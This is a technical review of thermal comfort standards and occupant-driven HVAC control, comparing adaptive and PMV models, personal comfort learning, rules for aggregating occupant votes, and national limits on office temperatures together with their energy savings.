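Standard 55 allows the adaptive limits only in buildings that have no mechanical cooling and whose occupants control the windows. That excludes nearly every building where software decides how much cooling to supply, even an office whose chiller is off for ten months of the year.

The difference in sensitivity between the two groups in RP-884 is one good reason for the restriction. Another is that an optimizing controller in a sealed building would hold the room at the upper limit every hot afternoon, and the people inside could do nothing about it. In a naturally ventilated office, the temperature reaches 28 °C because of that afternoon's weather, and people can respond to it. The surveys behind the formula contain no evidence on how people would feel if a controller held them at the limit.

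The arguments for extending the rule rest largely on newer data. Parkinson and colleagues repeated the 1998 analysis on 60,321 votes from 135 office buildings. About a quarter of the votes came from the original database, so the test was only partly independent. The slope for naturally ventilated buildings was 0.28, close to the original, but the comfort temperatures were somewhat higher. At an outdoor mean of 25 °C, the new line gives 26.7 °C, about a degree above the standard's.

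They also had enough mixed-mode buildings, which have both opening windows and air conditioning, to fit a line for them. Its slope was 0.24, much closer to the slope for naturally ventilated buildings than to the slope for air-conditioned ones. They therefore argue that ASHRAE should let mixed-mode buildings use the adaptive limits. In a study of mixed-mode offices in Brazil, however, people followed the adaptive model while the windows were open, but their comfort temperature depended much less on the weather when the air conditioning was running.

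Parkinson and colleagues suggest two ways to program such a building. A cautious controller uses the adaptive limits while the windows are open, stays near the top of them when cooling first comes on, and gradually lowers the temperature to the top of the PMV range if cooling continues for long. A more economical controller keeps the adaptive limits throughout and cools only to stop the room exceeding them. The second suits buildings that run mostly on natural ventilation and whose occupants understand how the building works. The Singapore Green Building Council's *Rethinking Thermal Comfort for People, Buildings and Cities* describes a building that already has the necessary equipment. Its management system switches between natural and mechanical cooling based on readings from a rooftop weather station and indoor sensors.

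The case for applying the adaptive model to fully air-conditioned buildings rests on the link between comfort and indoor temperature. Parkinson and colleagues found that a building's average indoor temperature accounted for 96 to 98% of the variation in comfort temperature, compared with 31 to 53% for outdoor temperature. The slope of the indoor relationship was the same for all three kinds of building. They conclude that people adapt to the temperatures they actually experience, mostly indoors, and that outdoor temperature predicts comfort in the model's formula only because the temperature inside an open building follows the weather.

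This fit is partly a product of arithmetic, because a building whose average vote is near neutral will have a calculated comfort temperature close to its average temperature. It is still impressive that votes stayed near neutral in buildings that differed so much. People may have grown used to the temperature, or they or a manager responding to complaints may have adjusted it until it suited them. Survey data from a single day cannot separate these explanations.

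Parkinson and colleagues recommend raising summer setpoints from the usual 22 °C or so to between 24 and 27 °C, the summer comfort zone that Standard 55 derives from PMV. They recommend doing this in small steps over a couple of weeks because they expect a sudden rise of up to five degrees to cause complaints. For sealed offices in summer, the leading advocates of adaptive comfort and the defenders of Fanger's model therefore largely agree that operators should stop overcooling.

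### Comfort standards in hot countries

*Indoor thermal comfort in the tropics* notes that most of the world uses standards developed for northern latitudes in the United States and Europe. Fanger's model rests mainly on data from American and Danish students, and the European adaptive formula on data from five European countries. RP-884 did include Bangkok, Singapore and five cities in Pakistan, but it had no data from India, China, Africa or South America. The newer database fills much of the gap in Asia, but the United Kingdom still contributes the most to its office sample. Africa supplied seven buildings and South America three, too few for Parkinson and colleagues to analyse either region separately.

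Differences in how people read the sensation scale are a second source of bias, and RP-884 estimated the size of the effect. In centrally controlled buildings where the outdoor temperature averaged 0 °C, people preferred a room about one degree warmer than the one they called neutral. At an outdoor average of 28 °C, they preferred it one degree cooler. A controller that aims for "neutral" in a hot country may therefore keep the room slightly too warm, so the biases in the standards may not all lead to overcooling.

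The strongest complaint is about the export of air-conditioned norms, which Brager and de Dear trace to a standard for fully climate-controlled buildings. Indraganti, Ooka and Rijal, in *Developing the adaptive model of thermal comfort for Indian office buildings*, object that Indian designers follow Standard 55 although nobody had validated it on Indian subjects. Manu, Shukla and colleagues (2016), who set out to give India its own standard, report in *Field studies of thermal comfort across multiple climate zones for the subcontinent* that designers of Indian offices typically aim for 22.5 ± 1 °C all year to meet the "Class A" specification in the international standards.

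Their India Model for Adaptive Comfort (IMAC) draws on 6,330 responses from 16 office buildings in Ahmedabad, Bangalore, Chennai, Delhi and Shimla. One researcher interviewed each worker while another measured the conditions at the desk, in summer, monsoon and winter. The coldest indoor reading was 13.4 °C and the hottest 39.8 °C. The team fitted separate formulas for naturally ventilated and mixed-mode buildings:

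| Model | Formula | Comfort at 15 °C outdoors | At 25 °C | At 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 55 | 0.31 × T + 17.8 | 22.5 °C | 25.6 °C | 27.1 °C |
| EN 16798-1 | 0.33 × T + 18.8 | 23.8 °C | 27.1 °C | 28.7 °C |
| IMAC, naturally ventilated | 0.54 × T + 12.83 | 20.9 °C | 26.3 °C | 29.0 °C |
| IMAC, mixed-mode | 0.28 × T + 17.87 | 22.1 °C | 24.9 °C | 26.3 °C |

(Each model averages the outdoor temperature T over a slightly different period.)

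The naturally ventilated formula is much steeper than ASHRAE's. It puts the comfort temperature about two degrees higher in hot weather and a degree and a half lower in cool weather, so a general preference for warmth can't fully explain the difference. The mixed-mode formula has a slope close to ASHRAE's, and its 90% band extends 3.5 K either side of the comfort temperature. With an outdoor mean of 25 °C, that band reaches 28.4 °C, so the room at 28 °C would pass in India even if it had an air conditioner.

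The steep slope is less certain than one would expect from the number of votes. Manu and colleagues divided the data by building and season into 54 groups, but only 23 gave a usable regression line, so they used the Griffiths method with a sensitivity of 0.16 for these buildings. With that value, the estimated neutral temperature for a group voting "slightly warm" at 30 °C is 23.8 °C, compared with 28 °C under the European value. They chose the low figure to avoid overstating adaptation, but it makes each estimate depend on a long extrapolation.

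The air-conditioned offices may matter more for automated control. Outdoor temperature had no significant effect on comfort there. PMV overestimated how warm people would feel, by about half a point at 21.5 °C and a full point at 29 °C. Average comfort temperatures were between 25.1 and 25.5 °C in every season, nearly three degrees above the usual design value of 22.5 °C. Only three buildings were air-conditioned, and their measured seasonal averages ranged from 23.7 to 26.1 °C, so they were not being held at the design value. Still, the votes do not support that value. *IMAC Assistant (India model for adaptive thermal comfort tool assistant)*, a listing by the building simulation association IBPSA-USA, describes a tool that turns the formulas into setpoints, with temperature data for 59 Indian cities.

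Studies elsewhere in Asia mostly found the same effect. Yao and colleagues cite a review of 11 Southeast Asian studies from 1937 to 1993, which put neutral temperatures between 25 and 30 °C, 1 to 6 °C above the ISO and ASHRAE recommendations. Later fieldwork had similar results, except in Malaysia. The effect also occurs in the cold. In one winter study, Tibetan residents felt neutral at about 5 °C below the temperature PMV predicted.

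China wrote such findings into its national standard, GB/T 50785. For buildings without mechanical heating or cooling, its limits move by 0.73 to 0.91 °C for each degree outdoors, more than twice as fast as the American and European limits. It also offers an adjusted PMV:

aPMV = PMV / (1 + λ × PMV)

The coefficient λ represents adaptation. In offices in the warmer zones, it is 0.21 when PMV is positive and −0.49 when it is negative. A PMV of +1 therefore becomes +0.83, while −1 becomes −0.67, so the standard allows for more tolerance of cold than of heat. The value for the room at 28 °C would fall from about +0.9 to +0.76, a modest correction that leaves it far from neutral.

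### Expectation, exposure or culture

Fanger accepted that the model overestimated how warm people felt in naturally ventilated buildings in hot countries. He and Jørn Toftum argued in *Extension of the PMV model to non-air-conditioned buildings in warm climates* (2002) that people there expect less of their buildings and so judge the same warmth less harshly. They proposed multiplying PMV by an expectancy factor, e, which depends on how long the weather stays warm and how common air conditioning is locally. If e is 0.7, the PMV for the room at 28 °C drops from +0.9 to about +0.6. The extended model agreed well with about 3,200 observations from Bangkok, Brisbane, Athens and Singapore.

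They made a second adjustment, for activity. People slow down in the heat, so the metabolic rate that a researcher looks up for "office work" is probably too high. This is a fair criticism of the field data, because RP-884 recorded an average of about 1.2 met at every indoor temperature, but standard activity tables would miss someone typing more slowly. The values in ISO 7730 imply that a metabolic rate 0.1 met lower raises the neutral temperature by about 0.4 °C. So part of the effect that de Dear and Brager attributed to psychology could be physical.

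As air conditioning spreads through a city, the expectancy factor e moves towards 1, and the model requires cooler rooms even in buildings that haven't changed. Under the model, contentment at 28 °C is also a sign of low standards, but an Indian office worker could equally say that colleagues in a sealed tower at 22 °C have become used to expensive cooling. Comfort votes can't be used to decide which description is right, because both predict the same votes.

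De Dear and Brager wrote that the adaptive view "complements rather than contradicts" Fanger's heat-balance view. They called his PMV a partially adaptive model because its clothing and air speed inputs capture much of what people do to stay comfortable, and they recommended it for centrally controlled buildings. How much PMV captures in other buildings is less certain. The 1998 study attributed half of the adaptive effect to clothing and air speed, but Parkinson and colleagues found that the heat-balance inputs, including humidity, explained about a third.

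It is doubtful that culture explains any of the rest. At similar outdoor temperatures, the Asian buildings in the newer database had comfort temperatures one or two degrees higher than the Western ones, and Parkinson and colleagues propose letting designers raise ASHRAE's line by up to 2 K in Asia and 1 K in Western countries. They also read the steeper Asian slope as a sign of greater adaptability, but that slope came from 14 naturally ventilated buildings and was not statistically significant. More importantly, the regional difference became negligible when they used indoor instead of outdoor temperature, which suggests that people in Asian offices were comfortable at higher temperatures because their rooms were warmer.

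A comparison by Yao and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate climate from custom. Guangzhou and Wollongong in Australia have the same type of climate, yet most models overestimated the warmth people reported in the Chinese sample and underestimated it in the Australian one. But the Chinese rooms were generally much hotter, and the Australian sample had only 365 votes, so the difference may not be cultural.

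Custom still matters, but largely through factors that a model can quantify. Yao and colleagues found that clothing varied less with temperature in their Indian data than elsewhere, and suggest that social custom requires some garments whatever the weather. A dress code has the same effect in London, and the right clothing insulation (clo) value accounts for both. Whether an office is run at 22 or 27 °C is also a matter of custom, and the people inside get used to that temperature.

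That makes exposure a risky basis for setting limits automatically. Parkinson and colleagues decline to recommend setpoints from their air-conditioned sample because its occupants had adapted to overcooling. A controller that used last month's indoor temperatures as evidence of what people want would continue the overcooling month after month, for example by holding 22 °C in Chennai.

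## Limits learned from each building's occupants

One way to break that loop is to ask people whether they would like the room warmer, cooler or unchanged. Supporters of the third view want each building to learn its limits from these answers, because a comfort band is meant to suit the people in the room, and an average over thousands of strangers may describe them badly.

People judge the same temperature differently. *Drivers of diversity in human thermal perception* (Schweiker, Huebner and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a field survey in which indoor temperature accounted for only 16% of the variation in votes. At any temperature between 22 and 28 °C, votes ranged from "much too cool" to "much too warm". The paper also cites tests in which existing models predicted only 30 to 50% of individual votes correctly.

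Clothing and activity explain some of the variation in the temperatures people prefer, but *Personal comfort models* (Kim, Zhou et al., 2018) cites an experiment in which preferred temperatures had a standard deviation of 2.6 °C with everything else equal. If preferences follow a bell curve with that spread, centred on the middle of the European summer range of 23 to 26 °C, only about 44% of people have an ideal temperature within the range. The others may still be content there, since many people tolerate a room a degree or two from their ideal.

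A standard that is exactly right about the population can still be wrong for a particular room, and small groups make this more likely because individual differences seldom cancel out among five people. With the same spread, about 20% of five-person rooms would have an average ideal temperature outside the band.

### Predicting one person's votes

Kim, Schiavon and Brager (2018), in a companion paper also called *Personal comfort models*, define such a model as one that predicts a single person's response and learns from that person's feedback. It should use cheaply collected data and update as new data arrive. It does not need to contain physics. For example, it might learn that someone asks for more warmth on mornings when the room is below 23 °C.

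An engineer gets a comfort band from the model by finding the temperatures at which it predicts the person will be content. Kim, Schiavon and Brager warn that votes on acceptability can give a wide band, while votes on preference can give a narrow one that takes a lot of energy to maintain.

The field study by Kim and colleagues followed 38 people in a northern Californian office between April and October 2016. Each person's chair had heating strips and fans and logged its settings every 20 seconds. The occupants answered a short survey three times a day. The researchers combined the answers with data on clothing, room conditions, ventilation and weather, and trained six machine-learning algorithms for each person. Four people always voted for "no change", so the algorithms had nothing to learn from their votes.

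The reported "accuracy" is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen vote of one kind, such as "warmer", than to a vote of another kind, averaged over the three possible answers. This differs from the percentage of correct answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The median person's result was 0.52 with PMV and 0.50 with the adaptive model. A typical personal model reached 0.68, and the best of the six algorithms for each person reached 0.73. The 0.73 is slightly inflated because the best algorithm was chosen after the results were known.

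The comparison was also somewhat unfair to PMV. The researchers calculated PMV with a clothing value of 0.6 clo for everyone, while the personal models used each person's reported clothing. They also split the votes at random into training and test halves, so a model could be tested on Tuesday's vote after learning from Monday's and Wednesday's, whereas a working controller has to predict future votes from past ones. Even so, PMV beat all six personal models for only two of the 34 people.

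A small Danish study found no such advantage. Aguilera, Toftum and Kazanci, of the Technical University of Denmark, collected 466 votes from six people in two university offices over 13 days and tested their models on the three whose votes varied most. The inputs were air temperature and humidity. The best learning method scored 0.73 on the same measure and PMV scored 0.70. But the researchers had chosen the values for clothing, activity and air speed that made PMV predict the votes best. This suggests that much of a personal model's benefit comes from correcting the standard model's assumptions, which an engineer could do without machine learning.

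Neither study used its models to run the building, but Jazizadeh's team did, with four office workers. The team learned each person's preferred temperature and chose the setpoint that came closest to all of them. This cut average daily airflow by 39%, according to Kim, Schiavon and Brager's review. The result is promising, but the group was very small and the figure is for airflow, not energy use.

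### Votes that move the setpoint

A building can also act on occupants' votes without modelling anyone. In *Thermovote*, Erickson and Cerpa (2012) tested this on 39 people in seven zones of a university building in Merced, California. Occupants used a phone or web page to vote on the seven-point sensation scale. Every ten minutes the system averaged the votes, used Fanger's equation to calculate the temperature change that would cancel the discomfort, and adjusted the setpoint. If the room had not yet reached the previous setpoint, the system delayed the adjustment.

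Before the trial, the building's operators had chosen setpoints with PMV, assuming 1.0 clo. Those setpoints were still in use during the first week, when only 25% of the office staff were satisfied or somewhat satisfied. After three weeks of voting, all of the staff were satisfied or somewhat satisfied, although only 67% felt neutral. In a graduate laboratory, satisfaction rose from zero to 80% over five months. There was no comparison group, and Erickson and Cerpa point out that people who feel in control tend to be more satisfied, so temperature may not explain all of the improvement.

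The reported energy saving was 10.1% relative to days with similar weather. This was in winter, and voting had made the offices about 1.2 °C warmer and the laboratory about 1.8 °C cooler. Another building might well use more energy if its occupants could vote, particularly if it had been underheated.

The University of California, Davis, tried voting on a much larger scale. In *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing*, Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues (2017) describe TherMOOstat, a campus app with five choices from "Hot" to "Cold". It received 12,000 votes from more than 100 buildings in 23 months, or about five per building per month, which is too few for software to act on reliably. Staff read the votes and decided what to do, which took the equivalent of one full-time job. The university tried automatic control only in the team's own small office building, where preliminary results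 showed savings of up to 30%.

Unlike a controller that learns only from votes, staff who read occupants' complaints could look for the cause. Thirty-one people sent 43 responses about a basement classroom, many of them complaining of heat. Staff found that a faulty program was sending too little air to three of the room's four air supply boxes. A controller using only the votes would have treated the complaints as a preference for cooler rooms and lowered the setpoint, which would not have fixed the airflow.

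### Wearable sensors and learned rewards

Voting takes effort, so some researchers try to infer comfort from the body. In *Personalized HVAC control system*, Feldmeier and Paradiso (2010) built sensors that located people in a building and took measurements on their bodies, then used the signals to control the air conditioning in a study of ten people. For *Personal thermal comfort models with wearable sensors*, Liu and colleagues collected votes from 14 people and recorded their skin temperature and heart rate for at least 20 hours a day over two to four weeks. They trained 14 models for each person but did not connect the models to a building.

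In August 2026, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues used those public data to train reinforcement-learning controllers in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*. They first built a model to predict thermal preference for each of the 14 people, training it on the earlier votes and testing it on the last 20%, which is a harder and more realistic test than a random split. A controller could raise or lower a simulated temperature by up to five degrees. Its reward was the predicted probability that the person would want no further change, minus penalties for intervening, switching between actions and estimated energy use.

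The best set of inputs gave an average accuracy of 71.5%, but this figure overstates how well the predictors worked. One person's predictor was right 89% of the time, the same as if it had always answered "no change", and its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was zero. Kappa was also close to zero for several other people.

The controllers had the same problem. One, trained with a method called Q-learning, chose "no change" about 98% of the time. Its actions matched people's recorded preferences in 69% of cases, but its kappa was slightly negative. The controller with the best agreement had a kappa of only 0.13. The paper also gives the Q-learning controller's average adjustment as about 2.6 °C, which can't be an average over all its decisions if 98% of them were zero and none exceeded 5 °C.

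The comfort scores are circular too, because the predictor that supplied the reward also scored the person's comfort afterwards. If a predictor always predicts "no change", the controller gets a perfect comfort score at any temperature. The data contained no indoor air temperatures or thermostat settings, and the experiment didn't heat or cool a real room, so it compares learning methods but can't show that anyone would be more comfortable.

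In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, a master's thesis at Delft, Korkusuz (2024) trained a controller on an occupant's thermostat changes, assuming that people adjust the thermostat when they are uncomfortable. The occupant and the building were both simulated. The controller kept PMV within ±0.6, compared with ±0.2 for one rewarded directly for a good PMV, which is a respectable result given that it had less information. But Korkusuz used PMV as the true measure of comfort, so the preferences the controller learned were the average of the students behind Fanger's model. The experiment shows that software can learn from occasional thermostat changes, but not whose comfort those changes would reflect in a real building.

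Large language models raise the same question about whose preferences they represent. They are useful for reading written feedback, since the comments at Davis often explained a complaint that a vote of "Hot" could not. Developers could also have a language model simulate occupants' votes to train a controller, but those votes would come from patterns in the model's training text. Describing an occupant in the prompt, such as a 45-year-old accountant in a cardigan, would add a stereotype rather than a measurement of anyone's comfort. Unless developers checked the simulated votes against real ones from the building, they would be replacing one population average with another drawn from people nobody could identify.

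### Five people and one thermostat

Even if a controller predicts each person's preference perfectly, it must still choose one temperature for people in a shared room who want different ones. Suppose five colleagues have ideal temperatures of 21, 22, 23, 25 and 26 °C. The table compares four ways to choose the setpoint and shows what happens if the person who wants 26 °C claims to want 30 °C.

| Rule | Setpoint | Largest gap from anyone's ideal | People within 1 K | Setpoint after the false claim |
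|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.4 °C | 2.6 K | 1 | 24.2 °C |
| Median | 23 °C | 3 K | 2 | 23 °C |
| Smallest worst-case gap | 23.5 °C | 2.5 K | 1 | 25.5 °C |
| Most people within 1 K | 22 °C | 4 K | 3 | 22 °C |

The first three rules give setpoints within half a degree of each other, but a false claim affects them very differently. The rule that protects the worst-off person is the easiest to exploit, because it depends only on the highest and lowest temperatures requested. One false claim raises its setpoint by 2 K to 25.5 °C, although one person wants 21 °C. Under the mean, the same claim raises the setpoint by 0.8 K. If the colleague who wants 21 °C retaliates by claiming 17 °C, both rules return to their original setpoints, so an honest person loses only when the other side exaggerates.

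When the setpoint is the median of the occupants' stated preferences, nobody can gain by lying about theirs. The person who wants 26 °C is already above the median of 23 °C, so claiming to want more would not change it. They could move it only by claiming to want less than 23 °C, which would make the room colder. However, the median ignores how far people are from the middle. If the two who like warmth wanted 29 and 30 °C, the setpoint would still be 23 °C.

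Choosing the temperature that suits the most people gives a setpoint of 22 °C, which satisfies a majority but leaves the other two occupants 3 and 4 K too cold. Exaggerating their preferences doesn't help these two, but stating more moderate ones can. If the person who wants 26 °C asks for 25 °C, a setpoint of 24 °C is within 1 K of three stated preferences and ties with 22 °C.

Kim, Schiavon and Brager describe how researchers have tried versions of most of these rules. Murakami's team used a majority vote. If our five colleagues vote repeatedly for "warmer" or "cooler", the temperature settles at their median, 23 °C, because three of them want it warmer below that point and three want it cooler above it. Ghahramani's team widened each person's acceptable range step by step when no temperature suited everyone. If our colleagues' ranges widen equally in both directions, they first overlap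 at 23.5 °C, the setpoint with the smallest worst-case gap. Another group gave employees more weight than visitors, a decision about status that no comfort data can justify.

Thermovote averaged occupants' sensation votes, so a person could move the setpoint further by exaggerating, and Erickson and Cerpa saw signs of this. Suppose one of five people feels slightly warm and the other four are neutral. An honest vote of +1 gives an average of 0.2, and with the building's clothing assumption the system would lower the setpoint by about 0.9 °C. A vote of "hot" (+3) would lower it by about 2.7 °C. Erickson and Cerpa considered offering only "hot", "neutral" and "cold", but then the system couldn't distinguish a slightly warm room from an unbearable one.

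### Silence, turnover and privacy

Occupants vote mostly to report discomfort. In a survey of about 50 TherMOOstat users, 98% said they voted when uncomfortable and 13% when comfortable. When someone who had voted earlier in the day stopped voting, Thermovote counted them as neutral. That is a reasonable guess if the system responds to votes, but Sanguinetti and colleagues note that software can't distinguish silent people who are comfortable from those who are out of the building or not using the app. Some users had lost patience. One complained of "ZERO response to my feedback", and another threatened to stop voting if nothing changed.

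Occupants who don't state a preference can change the result more than those who lie about theirs. If the colleagues who want 22 and 23 °C don't respond, the median of the remaining three is 25 °C, two degrees higher than before. The rule that suits the most people then gives at least 25 °C instead of 22 °C. Even with a rule that resists false claims, the temperature may therefore be set by the people who respond.

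Occupants also vote less over time. Aguilera and colleagues sent daily reminders, but participation still fell within 13 days. In the Californian office, a personal model needed about 64 votes on average before its predictions stabilized, or about a month of workdays at three votes a day. Some models had to stabilize again when new data showed a different pattern. A hot-desking office or a classroom may have new occupants before the model is ready. Kim, Schiavon and Brager suggest starting newcomers with data from similar people, which means using a population model again for the first few weeks. They also list several ways to give old votes less weight as people and seasons change, but found that only one research group had tested its method on real data.

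People who have adapted to an overcooled building may vote to keep it that way. An operator can test for this by raising the setpoint gradually and checking whether occupants begin to vote for the warmer temperatures.

How much privacy occupants give up depends on the method. Thermovote stored its votes without identifiers, and averaging votes doesn't require them. A personal model requires each vote to be linked to the person who cast it, and an employer could combine those records with other data about the same person. Wearables require occupants to give up much more privacy for a better thermostat setting, because heart rate recorded for 20 hours a day can reveal sleep and perhaps illness.

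### Heating the person instead of the room

Much of the conflict exists because people have to share one temperature. *Evolving opportunities for providing thermal comfort* (Brager, Zhang and Arens, 2015) argues that buildings should stop trying to provide the same conditions everywhere. A fan or a heated chair changes the conditions at one desk without affecting the neighbours. Such devices can offset roughly 2 to 3 °C of excess warmth or 7 to 10 °C of cold.

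At 23 °C, the colleague who wants 21 °C needs 2 K of cooling and the one who wants 26 °C needs 3 K of heating. Both are possible even on the cautious figures of 2 K for cooling and 7 K for heating, which would make everyone comfortable at any room temperature from 19 to 23 °C. The central controller would then have a 4 K band, whereas before no single temperature was within 2 K of everyone's ideal. That could save a good deal of heating in winter. The band is less helpful in summer because its upper limit depends on the person who prefers the coolest room and is 3 K stricter than the European one, so a stronger fan would help more than a better control algorithm.

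The devices also reduce the need for surveys. In the study by Kim and colleagues, models that used only the chairs' settings scored 0.69, close to the 0.73 for models that used all the data. People adjusted the chairs for their own benefit, so they kept supplying data without reminders and had no reason to exaggerate to outvote a colleague.

Chairs could eventually adjust themselves. In *Personal comfort model for automatic control of personal comfort systems*, Bogatu, Kazanci and colleagues (2022) predicted the overall thermal sensation of people using these systems with up to 72% accuracy. A chair with that accuracy would still make frequent mistakes, but each would affect only one person, who could correct it at once.

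Personal devices can waste energy when people bring them in to counteract the central system. Erickson and Cerpa found four portable heaters of 1,000 to 1,500 W in the areas they studied, and estimated that one 1,500 W heater could raise a week's energy use by about 7% across roughly a third of the zones. The savings from personal devices depend on the operator relaxing the central setpoint. If the room stays at 22 °C, the building uses energy to cool the air and then more energy to warm the people in it.

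## Limits set by governments to save energy or protect health

Overcooling an office makes its occupants cold and raises the building's energy bill, but it also harms people outside. Power stations emit more carbon dioxide, and on the hottest afternoons the extra demand strains a grid that other people rely on to keep cool. If the grid fails in a heatwave, some of them may die. Supporters of public limits argue that occupants, managers and the committees that write comfort standards shouldn't have the final say on the comfort band, because none of them is accountable for the harm outside the building.

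Overcooling American commercial buildings wastes about 0.5 quads of primary energy a year, or roughly 150 TWh, by a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in ACHR News' *Is it time to turn up the thermostat in the US*. India added about 50 million air conditioners between 2019 and 2024, according to IANS's *Geopolitics of air-conditioning machines amid soaring global temperatures* (2026), and researchers at Berkeley expect another 130 to 150 million over the coming decade.

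A tax on electricity could cover much of this cost without anyone having to set a temperature limit. But the person who sets an office thermostat often doesn't pay the bill. A tax also does little about dress codes. If only one bank lets its offices reach 27 °C, its staff will sweat in suits in front of clients, but if every office does so, staff can stop wearing suits.

### Where the wish for cool rooms comes from

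*Converging Conventions of Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience*, by the sociologist Elizabeth Shove (2002), examines where people's preference for cool offices came from, which bears on the objection that limits on cooling make them worse off. Once American engineers could produce any indoor climate, they had to decide which one to produce, and the young air-conditioning industry turned to laboratory studies of the body for a single answer that would hold everywhere. The resulting comfort zone was good for business because no natural climate stayed within it all the time. Shove quotes Gail Cooper's observation that "all towns became potential markets for air-conditioning".

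The comfort zone then passed into codes such as Standard 55, and engineers were reluctant to depart from them. Architects who could count on air conditioning left out verandas, overhanging eaves and layouts that let a breeze through. People who worked in steady indoor conditions no longer needed to rest through the hottest hours, and in 1999 Mexico banned the siesta in government offices. Shove quotes Humphreys as saying that people in a building always kept at 22 °C dress for 22 °C, and that if enough buildings are kept at that temperature, any other comes to feel uncomfortable. Shove calls the process a ratchet because each step makes it harder to go back.

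In *Debating the future of comfort* (2005), Heather Chappells and Shove argued that comfort is "a highly negotiable socio-cultural construct". They interviewed British policymakers and building professionals and described four possible futures for the indoor climate, each with a different demand for energy. They drew the political conclusion that a society can discuss which indoor climates and ways of life it wants before the design of its buildings determines them. They aimed to start that discussion, not to recommend a temperature.

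Shove overstates one step in the argument. The 2002 paper treats Fanger's equations as assuming a business suit, but clothing is one of their inputs. Fanger's tests on winter swimmers and people from the tropics also suggest that convention affects comfort more through clothes and expectations than through the body. The main point still holds, and field surveys in which people accept wider temperature ranges support it. If people want 22 °C because their offices are kept at 22 °C, their contentment is a weak argument for keeping that temperature. This doesn't justify 28 °C either, so someone still has to choose a temperature.

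The ratchet may be easier to reverse than Shove suggests. For *Keeping cool, Tokyo style*, Campbell (2026) interviewed Toru Suda, a Tokyo government employee, in July 2026, when the government was encouraging its staff to wear shorts, T-shirts and sneakers. Suda felt strange in shorts at first, but less so as more colleagues began to dress casually. This is only one person's account, but it describes Shove's mechanism working in reverse.

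### Three national limits

Tokyo's campaign grew out of Cool Biz, which Japan's environment ministry launched in 2005. Cool Biz is the best-known attempt to change office temperatures across a whole country. Spain and India later tried or proposed more forceful measures.

| | Japan, Cool Biz (2005) | Spain, emergency decree (2022) | India, proposal (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Rooms at 28 °C in summer | Cooling to no less than 27 °C, heating to no more than 19 °C | Settings between 20 and 28 °C |
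| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with fines | Would bind through the appliance itself |
| Exemptions | None needed | Hospitals, schools, gyms, hotel rooms and some others | Not settled |
| Measured result | About 460,000 tonnes of CO₂ saved in the first summer, a ministry estimate from a survey | No clean estimate | None yet |
| Position in 2026 | Still running | Lapsed in November 2023; the older limits of 26 and 21 °C remain | Apparently not in force |

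The 28 °C target makes sense only if people also wear lighter clothes. For desk work in still air at that temperature, Fanger's equation predicts a vote of about +1.4 for someone in a suit, with 45% dissatisfied. Ordinary summer office clothes cut the predicted share dissatisfied to about 22%. Shorts with a short-sleeved shirt (roughly 0.36 clo) cut it to about 15%, which is still above the 10% that the normal European category allows. The 28 °C figure is the top of the temperature range in Japan's hygiene rules for large buildings. Masahito Moriyama, who had worked on the campaign as an official, said in 2017 that there had been no scientific basis for choosing it.

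High energy prices were a motive again in 2026. AFP's *Too hot* (2026) describes Tokyo expanding the campaign as offices cut back on air conditioning.

Spain's decree barred cooling below 27 °C, while the country's workplace safety rules require rooms for sedentary work to stay between 17 and 27 °C. A controller applying both rules to an office that needed cooling would have had to keep it at exactly 27 °C. The safety rules set a maximum of 25 °C for light physical work, so the government accepted that shops and restaurants could be cooler than the decree's limit. This correction was sensible, since the standard model also gives a cooler range for people who stand and walk. It is hard to know how much energy the decree saved, because very high energy prices that year would have reduced demand anyway.

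In June 2025 India's power minister, Manohar Lal, announced a plan to stop new air conditioners from accepting a setting below 20 °C. The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said soon afterwards that such a limit would not come until after 2050. In June 2026 the Bureau of Energy Efficiency was still only recommending a setting, 24 °C, according to India TV News' *Is your AC increasing your electricity bill?* (2026). Workers in the air-conditioned offices that Manu and colleagues surveyed were most comfortable at about 25 °C, so the proposed limit would restrict only people who prefer much colder rooms.

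During a heatwave in July 2026, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, asked residents to set air conditioners to 78 °F (25.6 °C), saying the power grid was under heavy load. The News International's *Zohran Mamdani 78-degree AC rule gets viral* (2026) calls this a rule, though the post it quotes sounds more like an appeal. Hindustan Times' *'Change must begin with us'* (2026) reports that in October Hyderabad's water board asked its offices to switch off air conditioning after 5 pm because of worries about water supplies in an El Niño year. This measure limits hours of use rather than temperature, so a controller can apply it with an ordinary timetable.

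South Korea has kept a 28 °C cooling standard for public institutions for 46 years. 최 (2026), in *'46년 묵은' 공공기관 냉방온도 28도*, reports that critics at a parliamentary audit in October called for 26 °C. They pointed out that the country now has more solar power at midday than it can easily use. This is a good objection to any fixed limit meant to save energy, because an extra degree of cooling may now strain the power system very little at noon but a lot at 7 pm.

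### What a warmer setpoint saves

The most widely cited energy-saving figures come from *Extending air temperature setpoints* (Hoyt, Arens and Zhang, 2014). They simulated a three-storey office in seven American cities, changing the heating and cooling setpoints separately. Raising the cooling setpoint from 22.2 to 25 °C saved 29% of cooling energy on average and 27% of all HVAC energy. Lowering the heating setpoint from 21.1 to 20 °C saved 34% of the heat supplied at the room units, but only about 10% of all HVAC energy.

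Hoyt and colleagues deliberately calculated these percentages from the narrowest range in common use, 21.1 to 22.2 °C, so a building that starts at a warmer setting has less to gain. Based on their averages, an office that moves from 24.4 to 26.7 °C would save about 18% of its remaining HVAC energy. Spain's change from 26 to 27 °C would save around 8%, if Spanish offices behaved like the simulated ones and had complied with the old limit. Climate matters even more. With cooling set at 25.6 °C, the saving ranged from 2% in cold Duluth, Minnesota, to 58% in hot Miami.

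The averages also leave out existing buildings where only the thermostat settings change, the case most like an office under a government order. When Hoyt and colleagues examined this case, each zone's air unit had a minimum flow of 30% of its maximum, a common design value, and that much cold air kept the room well below the new cooling setpoint. In a south-facing zone in Chicago that was allowed to drift up to 30 °C, the temperature was at the heating setpoint of 21.1 °C for more than half of the occupied hours, with the heaters warming air that the building had just cooled. The saving was close to zero. Cutting the minimum flow to 10% saved an average of 31% with no change to the thermostat, so an inspector looking for energy savings might do better to check the airflow settings first.

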